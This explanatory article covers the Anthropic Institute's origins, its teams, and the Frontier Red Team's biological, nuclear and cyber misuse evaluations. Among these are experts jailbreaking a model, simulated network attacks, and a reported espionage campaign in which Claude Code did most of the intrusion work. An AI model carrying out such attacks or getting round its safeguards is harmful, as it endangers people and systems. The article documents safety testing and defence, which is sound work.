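# The three research teams merged into the Anthropic Institute: what they published before and what the merger changed

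## The three teams and the decision to merge them

The Anthropic Institute is a research unit inside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that builds the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced it on 11 March 2026 and formed it from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the capabilities of the company's strongest models, especially those that affect security. Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude and how that use affects them, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute. It is not a separate legal entity, so its researchers publish findings about their own employer's products.

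### The company

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its products are large language models, systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. People in the industry call the most capable models at any given time frontier models, so a model loses the label once newer ones surpass it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, restates that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to hold the company to this purpose. The trustees own no shares, as Anthropic (2026) repeated in July when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal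 Reserve, joined them. They elect a majority of the board, which in early October 2026 meant four of seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

The Trust has less control over Anthropic than that majority suggests. Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and they now trade on Nasdaq. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Clark is one of those founders, and Lake, in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (2026), put his fortune after the listing at an estimated $23.3 billion. Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, but the pledge is revocable. The person in charge of studying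 Anthropic's effects on the world therefore has a large financial stake in its share price.

### The teams before the merger

In November 2025, four months before the merger, Anthropic's *Research* page listed four teams: Interpretability, Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team. Interpretability, which works out what happens inside a language model, and Alignment, which tries to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless, stayed outside the Institute. The page listed no economics team, although two of its ten publications were about AI's economic effects.

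**The Frontier Red Team.** In computer security, a red team tries to break into its own organisation's systems so that the organisation can repair weak points before an intruder finds them. Red teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it do harm or reveal dangerous abilities. Logan Graham helped found the Frontier Red Team in 2022 and led it. In *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), he explains that his team aims to protect society from the company's own models, whereas an ordinary red team protects a company from outsiders. Graham previously earned a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology.

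The team grew slowly, from 11 people in December 2024 (Schechner, The Wall Street Journal) to about 15 in September 2025 (Goldman), including three physicists and a bioengineering specialist. Anthropic described the team's blog, started in August 2025, as covering what frontier models mean for national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The team's test results were also used in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models come closer to dangerous abilities.

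Goldman reported that, unlike similar groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the team was explicitly tasked with making its findings public and was part of the company's policy division. It reported to Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leadership. Clark called the team's placement in policy "very intentional" and said its evidence was meant to guide both company decisions and public debate.

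Outsiders saw a commercial side to this. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and researches red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. Weedon thought the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy." Clark did not really dispute the commercial benefit. He expected the work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, but insisted that safety was the main motive. Anthropic can have both motives, so it is hard for an outsider to tell from a published finding alone which one led Anthropic to publish it.

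**Societal Impacts** is the oldest of the three teams. Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist who had been the founding research director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, started it and still leads it. The fullest account of its early years is *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile for The Verge (Field, 2025). Ganguli's friend Clark recruited him about four years before the profile appeared, with the very broad brief of ensuring that AI "interacts positively with people." Anthropic was then a research lab with no products, and Ganguli worked alone.

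Esin Durmus became the team's second member in February 2023, a month before Anthropic launched Claude. Before the launch, the team could only test models and guess how people would use them. Afterwards, thousands and then millions of people were using Claude, but the researchers could not see what for. They built Clio, a tool that automatically groups conversations so that researchers see themes and totals instead of individual chats. Much of the team's later work depends on it. By December 2025 the team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000.

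In November 2025, Anthropic described the team as a technical research team that works closely with the policy and safeguards teams and explores how AI is used in the real world. Ganguli told Field that its job was to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to keep quiet, and to tell both Anthropic's leaders and the public. Field found no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. Members said they had seen no tangible reason to doubt the leadership's support, but Anthropic's press staff sat in on the interviews throughout, and the company has to approve the team's work.

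Their complaints were more practical. Most told Field that they had more ideas than time. They also wanted the company to use their research more to improve Claude, and Ganguli hoped to hire soon. The merger came with a promise to expand the team, which met at least one of these wishes.

**Economic Research.** The economics work grew out of Societal Impacts. Field reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote to Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. The result was the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring dataset and report on the kinds of work people use Claude for. The first edition came out in February 2025 with Ganguli as last author, the position that usually indicates the senior researcher.

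Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and in June 2025 Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program, a programme of research grants and policy proposals. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* tied the launch to that prediction, while Anthropic presented the programme as an extension of the Index. Peter McCrory, by then Anthropic's head of economics, said in a June 2026 podcast interview that he had joined a year earlier to help build the economic research programme. The interview appears in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. McCrory had previously been a research economist at LinkedIn and, before that, a US economist at J.P. Morgan.

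It is less clear when the economists became a separate team, but job adverts give a rough date. By September 2025 Anthropic was advertising for an *Economist, Policy*. By February 2026 it was advertising a nearly identical job, with the same sentence about developing the Index, as *Research Economist, Economic Research*. So the economists seem to have moved from a policy label to a research label during the winter before the merger. The team studies how AI is reshaping work, productivity and economic opportunity, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page. Anthropic has since shortened the team's name to Economics, as the list of teams on its *Societal Impacts* page shows.

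### The announcement of 11 March 2026

Anthropic described the Institute as "bringing together and expanding" the three teams, with a staff of machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Field reported in The Verge article *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that it started with about 30 people. Subtracting the earlier counts of 15 for the Frontier Red Team and nine for Societal Impacts leaves about six economists and new arrivals. This is a rough estimate because the three counts come from different months, but it suggests that the economics team was small. Clark expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future.

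Field and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* called the institute an internal think tank, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) called it a business unit. "Business unit" is closer to its legal position, although "think tank" better describes its output.

Anthropic later wrote, in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), that it keeps activities such as safety research in-house because they have both a public benefit and commercial value. It did not mention the Institute, but the argument fits it. The same announcement set up a fund for large donations, which did get its own legal entity, a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic.

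Clark took the new title of Head of Public Benefit after more than five years in charge of policy. According to his website biography, he had been a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI, and he still writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research. His policy job largely involved persuading politicians. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Clark was preparing to tour Congress with Amodei to warn members about the speed of AI progress and ask for a federal transparency law. His job at the Institute is to produce evidence, some of which his former policy colleagues will presumably use.

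The company also named three founding hires:

- Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and before that a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, came to lead work on AI and the rule of law.
- Anton Korinek, an economics professor on leave from the University of Virginia, joined Economic Research to study how very powerful AI could change the nature of economic activity.
- Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, came to connect the economics work with the training and development of Anthropic's models.

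Field noted that Hitzig had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She has a doctorate in economics from Harvard, and the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy lists her as an incoming assistant professor. All three hires thus had university ties. Researchers who could work elsewhere can more easily object if an employer withholds their results, although nobody at Anthropic gave that as a reason for choosing them.

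Botvinick and Korinek were to study AI's effects on the law and the economy, while Hitzig was to bring findings back to the people who build the models. Hitzig's task is close to what the members of Societal Impacts had told Field they were missing.

Anthropic said that the Institute would also start new teams, beginning with work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. A small analytical staff would pull the research together and publicise it. The company also promised a "two-way street", in which the Institute would talk with workers and industries facing displacement and use what it learned to inform its own studies and the company's decisions. A detailed research agenda followed only in May 2026.

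### Public Policy stays separate

Clark's former team, Public Policy, did not join the Institute. Sarah Heck, previously Anthropic's head of external affairs, took it over. She had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and at the White House National Security Council. Heck reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). Her team argues for the company's positions on issues such as model transparency, export controls on advanced chips and the effect of data centres on household energy bills, and its federal affairs staff includes registered lobbyists from both parties. Axios wrote in March that Anthropic was tripling the team, but the company told Field that the team had already tripled in 2025.

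Anthropic did not explicitly say why it divided the work this way, but its wording suggests that it was separating advocacy from inquiry. Anthropic wrote that Public Policy covers areas where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives," while the Institute received a list of open questions, including who should know if AI systems begin to improve themselves and how society should govern such systems.

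The change moved the Frontier Red Team out of the division it had shared with the company's advocates in Washington. This addresses only part of Weedon's point about incentives, because the team kept the same boss, who is a co-founder and large shareholder. The people on the two sides also knew each other's work well. Heck, for example, had been Anthropic's spokesperson for the Economic Futures Program in June 2025, when she was head of policy programmes and partnerships.

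### Reasons and timing

Anthropic's main argument for the Institute was that AI was advancing quickly. The company wrote that it had needed two years to release its first commercial model, and only three more to build models that could discover severe security flaws, do a wide range of real work and begin to accelerate AI development itself. It expected far more dramatic progress in the following two years, and said that society would soon have to face the consequences for jobs, security and control. Its other argument was that only the developers of frontier models have some information about them, and it said the Institute would report candidly on what the company was learning.

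The point about access is strong for this research, because no outsider can see how millions of people use Claude or test a model months before its release. This also makes the results hard to check, since an outsider who doubts a finding usually cannot see the data behind it.

Clark's personal reasons were similar. He told Field that he expected powerful AI, Anthropic's term for roughly what others call artificial general intelligence, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Looking back on 2025, he found he had given more attention to policy matters such as SB 53, a California bill on transparency for AI developers, than to AI research and other subjects he cared about.

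The announcement came during a fight with the US government. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had issued a memo with new contract terms requiring "all lawful use" of AI, as Stephanie Pell recounted in the Brookings podcast *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. Anthropic kept its bans on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop Anthropic's customers from using its technology in their own work for the military. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using it, as Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* reported.

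Anthropic sued 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President, alleging that the government had illegally blacklisted it because of those limits. Anthropic said in court filings that at least hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. It announced the Institute a couple of days after suing.

Clark told Field that the Institute had been in the works for a while and that he had been thinking about such a role since November. He said the dispute had not "directly changed" the planned research, though he felt it had confirmed the decision to give the public more information.

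Clark is the only source for the November date. He told The Transcript Desk that he went on paternity leave that month and returned in February, so much of the preparation must have been done by others or in a few weeks. Other dates do not depend on him. Axios reported the plan for a Washington office in September 2025, well before the Pentagon's memo, and the economists had their new research title by February. Anthropic is also unlikely to have recruited all three founding hires in the couple of days after it went to court. So the lawsuit is very unlikely to have caused the merger, though the company could choose which week to announce it.

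## Frontier Red Team: tests for biological and cyber misuse, 2023 to 2025

To apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to measure what each new model could help an attacker do. Between 2023 and 2025 the Frontier Red Team did much of this work, mainly in biology and computer security. Knowledge in both fields is dual-use, meaning it can help an attacker as well as a vaccine researcher or a network administrator.

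### How a dangerous-capability test works

A test begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system and what they would need from it. For biology, the team asked specialists which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to get it right. A single alarming answer matters little, because causing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information.

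Anthropic's policy also distinguishes between the people a model might help. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, concerns people with a basic scientific or technical education who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In biology, the tests for the next level, ASL-4, measure whether a model substantially helps experts who are developing new threats. Each level needs its own tests because a model with good textbook knowledge could help a novice a great deal but a specialist hardly at all.

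The testers then build tasks. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest, because a computer can mark them. In longer tasks, the model gets software tools and has to work through a problem with many steps. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. Anthropic usually expresses uplift, the difference the model makes, as the first group's average score divided by the second's. Where possible, the testers use a version of the model without its safety training, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

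Finally, the testers decide which scores should lead to action. On two long virology tasks in 2025, for example, a score below 50% was evidence that a model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80% was evidence that it did. Scores in between called for more testing. Anthropic weighs all the test results together, so the decision depends a good deal on its own judgement.

### The 2023 project with biosecurity experts

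Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early version of this method. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who questioned its model about designing and acquiring biological weapons. The experts used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring, and they learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to answer questions it should refuse.

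The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at their own level. This was rare in most areas they studied but more frequent in others. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology and enable them to do things they could not do with the internet alone. Both effects were probably small in 2023, but Anthropic thought the risk could become real within two to three years.

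The company adjusted Claude's training so that it could better tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It also added classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into categories, to make it harder for a user to collect the many pieces of expert-level information an attack would require.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and gave no scores or names, although it briefed governments and other AI labs. The study also had no control group, so the claim that the model offered more than the internet rested on the experts' opinion. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, because it listed a comparison with a search engine among the most important experiments to run repeatedly. Controlled trials of this kind have since become central to its biological testing, and conversations with experts, the 2023 approach,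 are now one of several tests.

### Biological trials in 2025

By March 2025 the team had a year of new results from four model releases, which it summarised in Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). Claude's knowledge had changed the most. Within a year, it had gone from below expert virologists to well above them on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Claude was also close to human experts at understanding laboratory protocols, but still worse at interpreting scientific figures.

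The team also ran small trials in which Anthropic employees and participants from a company called Sepal AI had to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups with access to Claude seemed to do better than groups with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Experts who questioned the model disagreed. Some noticed better knowledge of certain steps, while others thought it made too many critical errors to be of real use. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice but were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold.

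Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It reported a larger version of the planning trial in the models' system card, a technical report. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans, and the consultancy Deloitte graded them. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

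| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet-only group | up to 2.8×: acceptable; 5× or more: significant additional risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50%: no ASL-3 needed; above 80%: ASL-3 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | same as task 1 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons-related questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

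Opus 4's results were mixed. It passed the upper threshold on one virology task, but it outperformed experts on 17 of the knowledge questions, one fewer than its predecessor. In the planning trial, its result was below 2.8, the limit of what Anthropic considered acceptable risk. But the groups were small and the scores varied by about 13 percentage points around each average, so the true figure could easily have been higher.

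Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it decided that it could not rule out the need for them, although the result of its main trial had not crossed the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 without those safeguards. The decision on Opus 4 is the clearest case from these years of the team's tests affecting a product. It came 22 months after the 2023 report, slightly sooner than the two to three years predicted in that report.

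The main effect on users was a new set of classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. As of September 2025, only Opus 4 and closely related models had them. Anthropic also saw a business advantage in the testing. It wrote in the March post that the work "helps us move faster, not slower," because agreed thresholds let the company develop stronger models with more confidence. This fits Weedon's view that safety work can also serve a company's strategy.

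### Knowledge and real-world harm

The main objection to these tests is that they measure a model's knowledge, when lack of knowledge may not be what stops most would-be attackers. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They found that models were quickly reaching top scores on most public question sets. They argued that a low score is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret, because the questions leave out many of the difficulties of real laboratory work. The tests largely omitted physical skills and access to equipment.

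Ho and Berg also complained that Deloitte's grading scheme for the planning trial was not public, so readers could not tell what a score of 63% meant. The thresholds were puzzling too, since five times the internet group's score of 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. They accepted that publishing some details might help an attacker, but doubted that this explained everything the companies left out. They also pointed out that a company has an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, since finding them means more safety work.

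Even so, they thought that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not show whether Opus 4 was dangerous or safe. Anthropic's testing was also the most thorough of the eight companies', with ten biological tests for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

The Frontier Red Team answered its sceptics in September in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), giving two reasons for concentrating on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardised laboratory supplies have removed some of the practical obstacles that once protected the public. The team also argued that an AI model is more useful to an attacker than a website because it can help at once when something goes wrong. The team described the danger as improbable but very serious.

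In 2024 the team ran a pilot study of practical skills in a laboratory with eight people, some of whom could use Claude. Access to Claude made no visible difference. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and the team took this as a sign that tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than many people believed. Anthropic acknowledged that eight people doing fairly basic tasks could not settle the question, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

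In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results of a trial supported by both of those funders, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

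Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users got further through the intermediate steps, and AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants often failed to get accurate answers on the more specialised tasks, and novices may have been unable to recognise wrong answers.

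These results support the sceptics more than the team, partly for a reason neither side had stressed. Growing cells, which supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, was easier than expected, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it. This agrees with the 2024 pilot. Almost no one completed the other core tasks, with or without AI.

However, the trial cannot rule out a real effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

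The gap between written and practical tests is large. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI did much better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Anthropic's planning trial was also a written test, so its figure of 2.53 is weak evidence of what the same people could have done in a laboratory.

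High scores are still relevant. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A small probability of that many deaths can justify precautions even if most novices would fail.

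Anthropic has since become more cautious. It launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explained in August, and later narrowed the restriction. The uncertainty about what the tests mean therefore has practical consequences, since a block that broad also affects legitimate researchers.

### Nuclear information

A private company cannot easily test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant information is secret. In early 2024 Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Government staff tested Claude in a classified environment and gave the company only general results and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results or run its own tests of the model's nuclear knowledge.

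After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a safeguard. The NNSA provided a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, classified at a level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They could not show private user conversations to the government, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

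Together, these percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Conversations about nuclear matters of any kind are rare in real use, so a test with relatively few harmless prompts could not show how many false alarms to expect. After Anthropic applied the classifier to part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about the news during a period of tension in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

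Anthropic offered the method to other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders are unlikely to learn much more about it. On its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can be hazardous, and promises to release material only after experts have reviewed it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In computer security, the team could test models under much more realistic conditions, since hacking takes place on computers. It often used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into software. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one set of challenges for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude's success rate on a harder set called Cybench had risen from about 5% to about a third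 within a year. The team also wrote new challenges to make sure that Claude had not seen the answers during training.

A real attack usually involves many computers, and this was much harder for the models. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One replicated the network of Equifax, a credit agency from which hackers had stolen a large amount of personal data. All the researchers were from Carnegie Mellon University except Keane Lucas, who was on the Frontier Red Team.

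Without help, the models failed almost completely. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which stole one of 25 files in one attempt. The models often chose actions that led nowhere, or chose a sensible action but got the details of the command wrong. The researchers then wrote a toolkit called Incalmo, which let a model choose general steps and handled the technical details for it. With Incalmo, the models took over five of the ten networks completely and four partly.

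The Incalmo toolkit mattered more than model size, since small models with it did better than large ones without it. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the people who wrote it, but once one person has written such a toolkit, others can use it. The tests were also easier than real attacks in some ways. Anthropic pointed out in a June summary that nobody was defending the networks, that the attacks used only known vulnerabilities, and that the researchers had designed parts of the toolkit for these particular scenarios.

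Singer and colleagues promised to release the networks and tools to other researchers, so outsiders can check this work more easily than the biological trials. They argued that Incalmo's limited set of attacks reduced the harm it could do, but acknowledged that others could extend it.

Anthropic also had an outside company, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), test its new models on 48 challenges. Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* describes Opus 4 as much better than earlier models at forming an idea about a weakness and testing it. Both models still lost track of their plans easily. Sonnet 4 once could not save a file because a folder was missing, so it created the folder, but then tried something else instead of saving the file. Irregular carried out the evaluation together with Anthropic, so it was only partly independent.

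### Competitions against people

In the spring of 2025, Lucas noticed that PicoCTF, a hacking competition for students, had just begun. He entered Claude on a whim, he told Axios in *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), and the results surprised the team. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes the seven competitions Claude had taken part in by the end of June.

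| Competition in 2025 | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional collegiate qualifier, February | defending a network | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | challenges for students | 297th of 10,460; solved 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human, March | challenges | 30th of 161; solved 19 of 20 |
| Western Regional collegiate final, March | defending a network | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | expert challenges | solved none |
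| DEF CON qualifier, April | expert challenges | solved none |
| Airbnb, June | teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180; solved 15 of 30 |

Anthropic wrote that Claude often finished in the top 25%. On these figures, it did so in three of the seven competitions. It solved nothing at the two hardest, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF did no better. These results are easier to verify than most of the team's, because other people set the challenges and kept the scores. But the comparison with people was not always equal. In the February qualifier, the organisers attacked Claude's network less aggressively than the human teams' networks, and in the final Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

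Claude's main strength was speed. At the Airbnb competition it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days. At HackTheBox it started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving apartments. If it had started on time, it would have come 22nd and finished ahead of the seven other AI teams.

Claude failed in some ways that no human would have. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged on. The text images of fish filled Claude's working memory, and by the time the system had summarised them and started afresh, Claude had lost track of its task. In a long defensive exercise, it stopped working and began writing philosophical reflections on security. The team could not fully explain why. The team concluded that AI would make simple attacks easier to automate, which would probably favour attackers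 in the near term.

That prediction soon proved right. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that attackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against real targets, and that it had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, including moving through networks and extracting data. A few months earlier, models had needed Incalmo to do these things even in undefended simulations.

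The think tank RAND found a similar change. In an earlier study, people with AI assistance almost never solved RAND's harder hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models from 2026 solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance. An AI model can do most of the work of hacking itself, while in biology it still depends on a person's work in the laboratory, so real attacks followed good test results much sooner in hacking.

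Anthropic had started to change its approach before it disclosed the espionage campaign. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) called the moment an inflection point and said the company had worked to make Claude better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now matched or beat Opus 4.1 at this, though Opus 4.1 had been the company's best model two months earlier. The Frontier Red Team would spend much of 2026 looking for such flaws in software that people use.

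## Frontier Red Team: finding software vulnerabilities, 2026

The Frontier Red Team had its first large results in finding unknown software flaws before the merger of 11 March 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. These libraries are ready-made components whose code anyone can read and reuse in other programs, so one flaw can end up in many products. Their maintainers are often volunteers.

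### The search of Firefox

The best-documented search for vulnerabilities before the merger was in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, took part. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described the search on 6 March, five days before Anthropic announced the Institute.

The project began as a test of the model. In late 2025 the team noticed that Claude could solve almost every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. It wanted a harder test and chose Firefox, which has complex code that many people have already searched for flaws. The team first gave Claude old versions of the browser, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the vulnerabilities that people had found in them. Claude might have seen some of these in its training data, so the team then had it search the current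 version, where any unreported flaw would be a real discovery.

Claude started with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of most websites. After twenty minutes it reported a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the error, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a fix that Claude had written. Meanwhile, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

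The team had planned to check each crash by hand, but a Mozilla researcher asked it to submit them all in bulk instead, including any that might be unrelated to security. Claude went through nearly 6,000 files, and the team submitted 112 reports. Mozilla then decided which were security flaws and patched the browser itself. It counted 22 vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 14 were of high severity, seven moderate and one low. Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

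The 14 high-severity flaws equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla repaired in 2025. In Anthropic's chart of Firefox vulnerabilities by month, Claude's 22 were more than all sources together had reported in any month of that year. These numbers are stronger evidence than most of the team's results because Mozilla decided what counted as a vulnerability. However, most of the detail about how Mozilla checked the reports comes from Anthropic.

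Ben Asher and colleagues attributed part of the success to "task verifiers", tools that give the model automatic feedback on whether it has achieved its goal. In Firefox, a crash clearly signaled to Claude that it had found something. For repairs, the team used one tool to check that the flaw was gone and another to check that the program still worked.

The team also tested whether Claude could exploit the flaws. Claude rarely succeeded, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. The team concluded that defenders had an advantage for now, but doubted that it would last long.

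### Project Glasswing

The advantage lasted about a month. On 7 April, four weeks after the merger, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

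Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using it. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair important software first. Anthropic meanwhile planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. The first model's measured abilities clearly restricted its release, which is the kind of influence the Institute claims for its analyses. The announcement referred readers to the Frontier Red Team's blog for technical details but did not mention the Institute.

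The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

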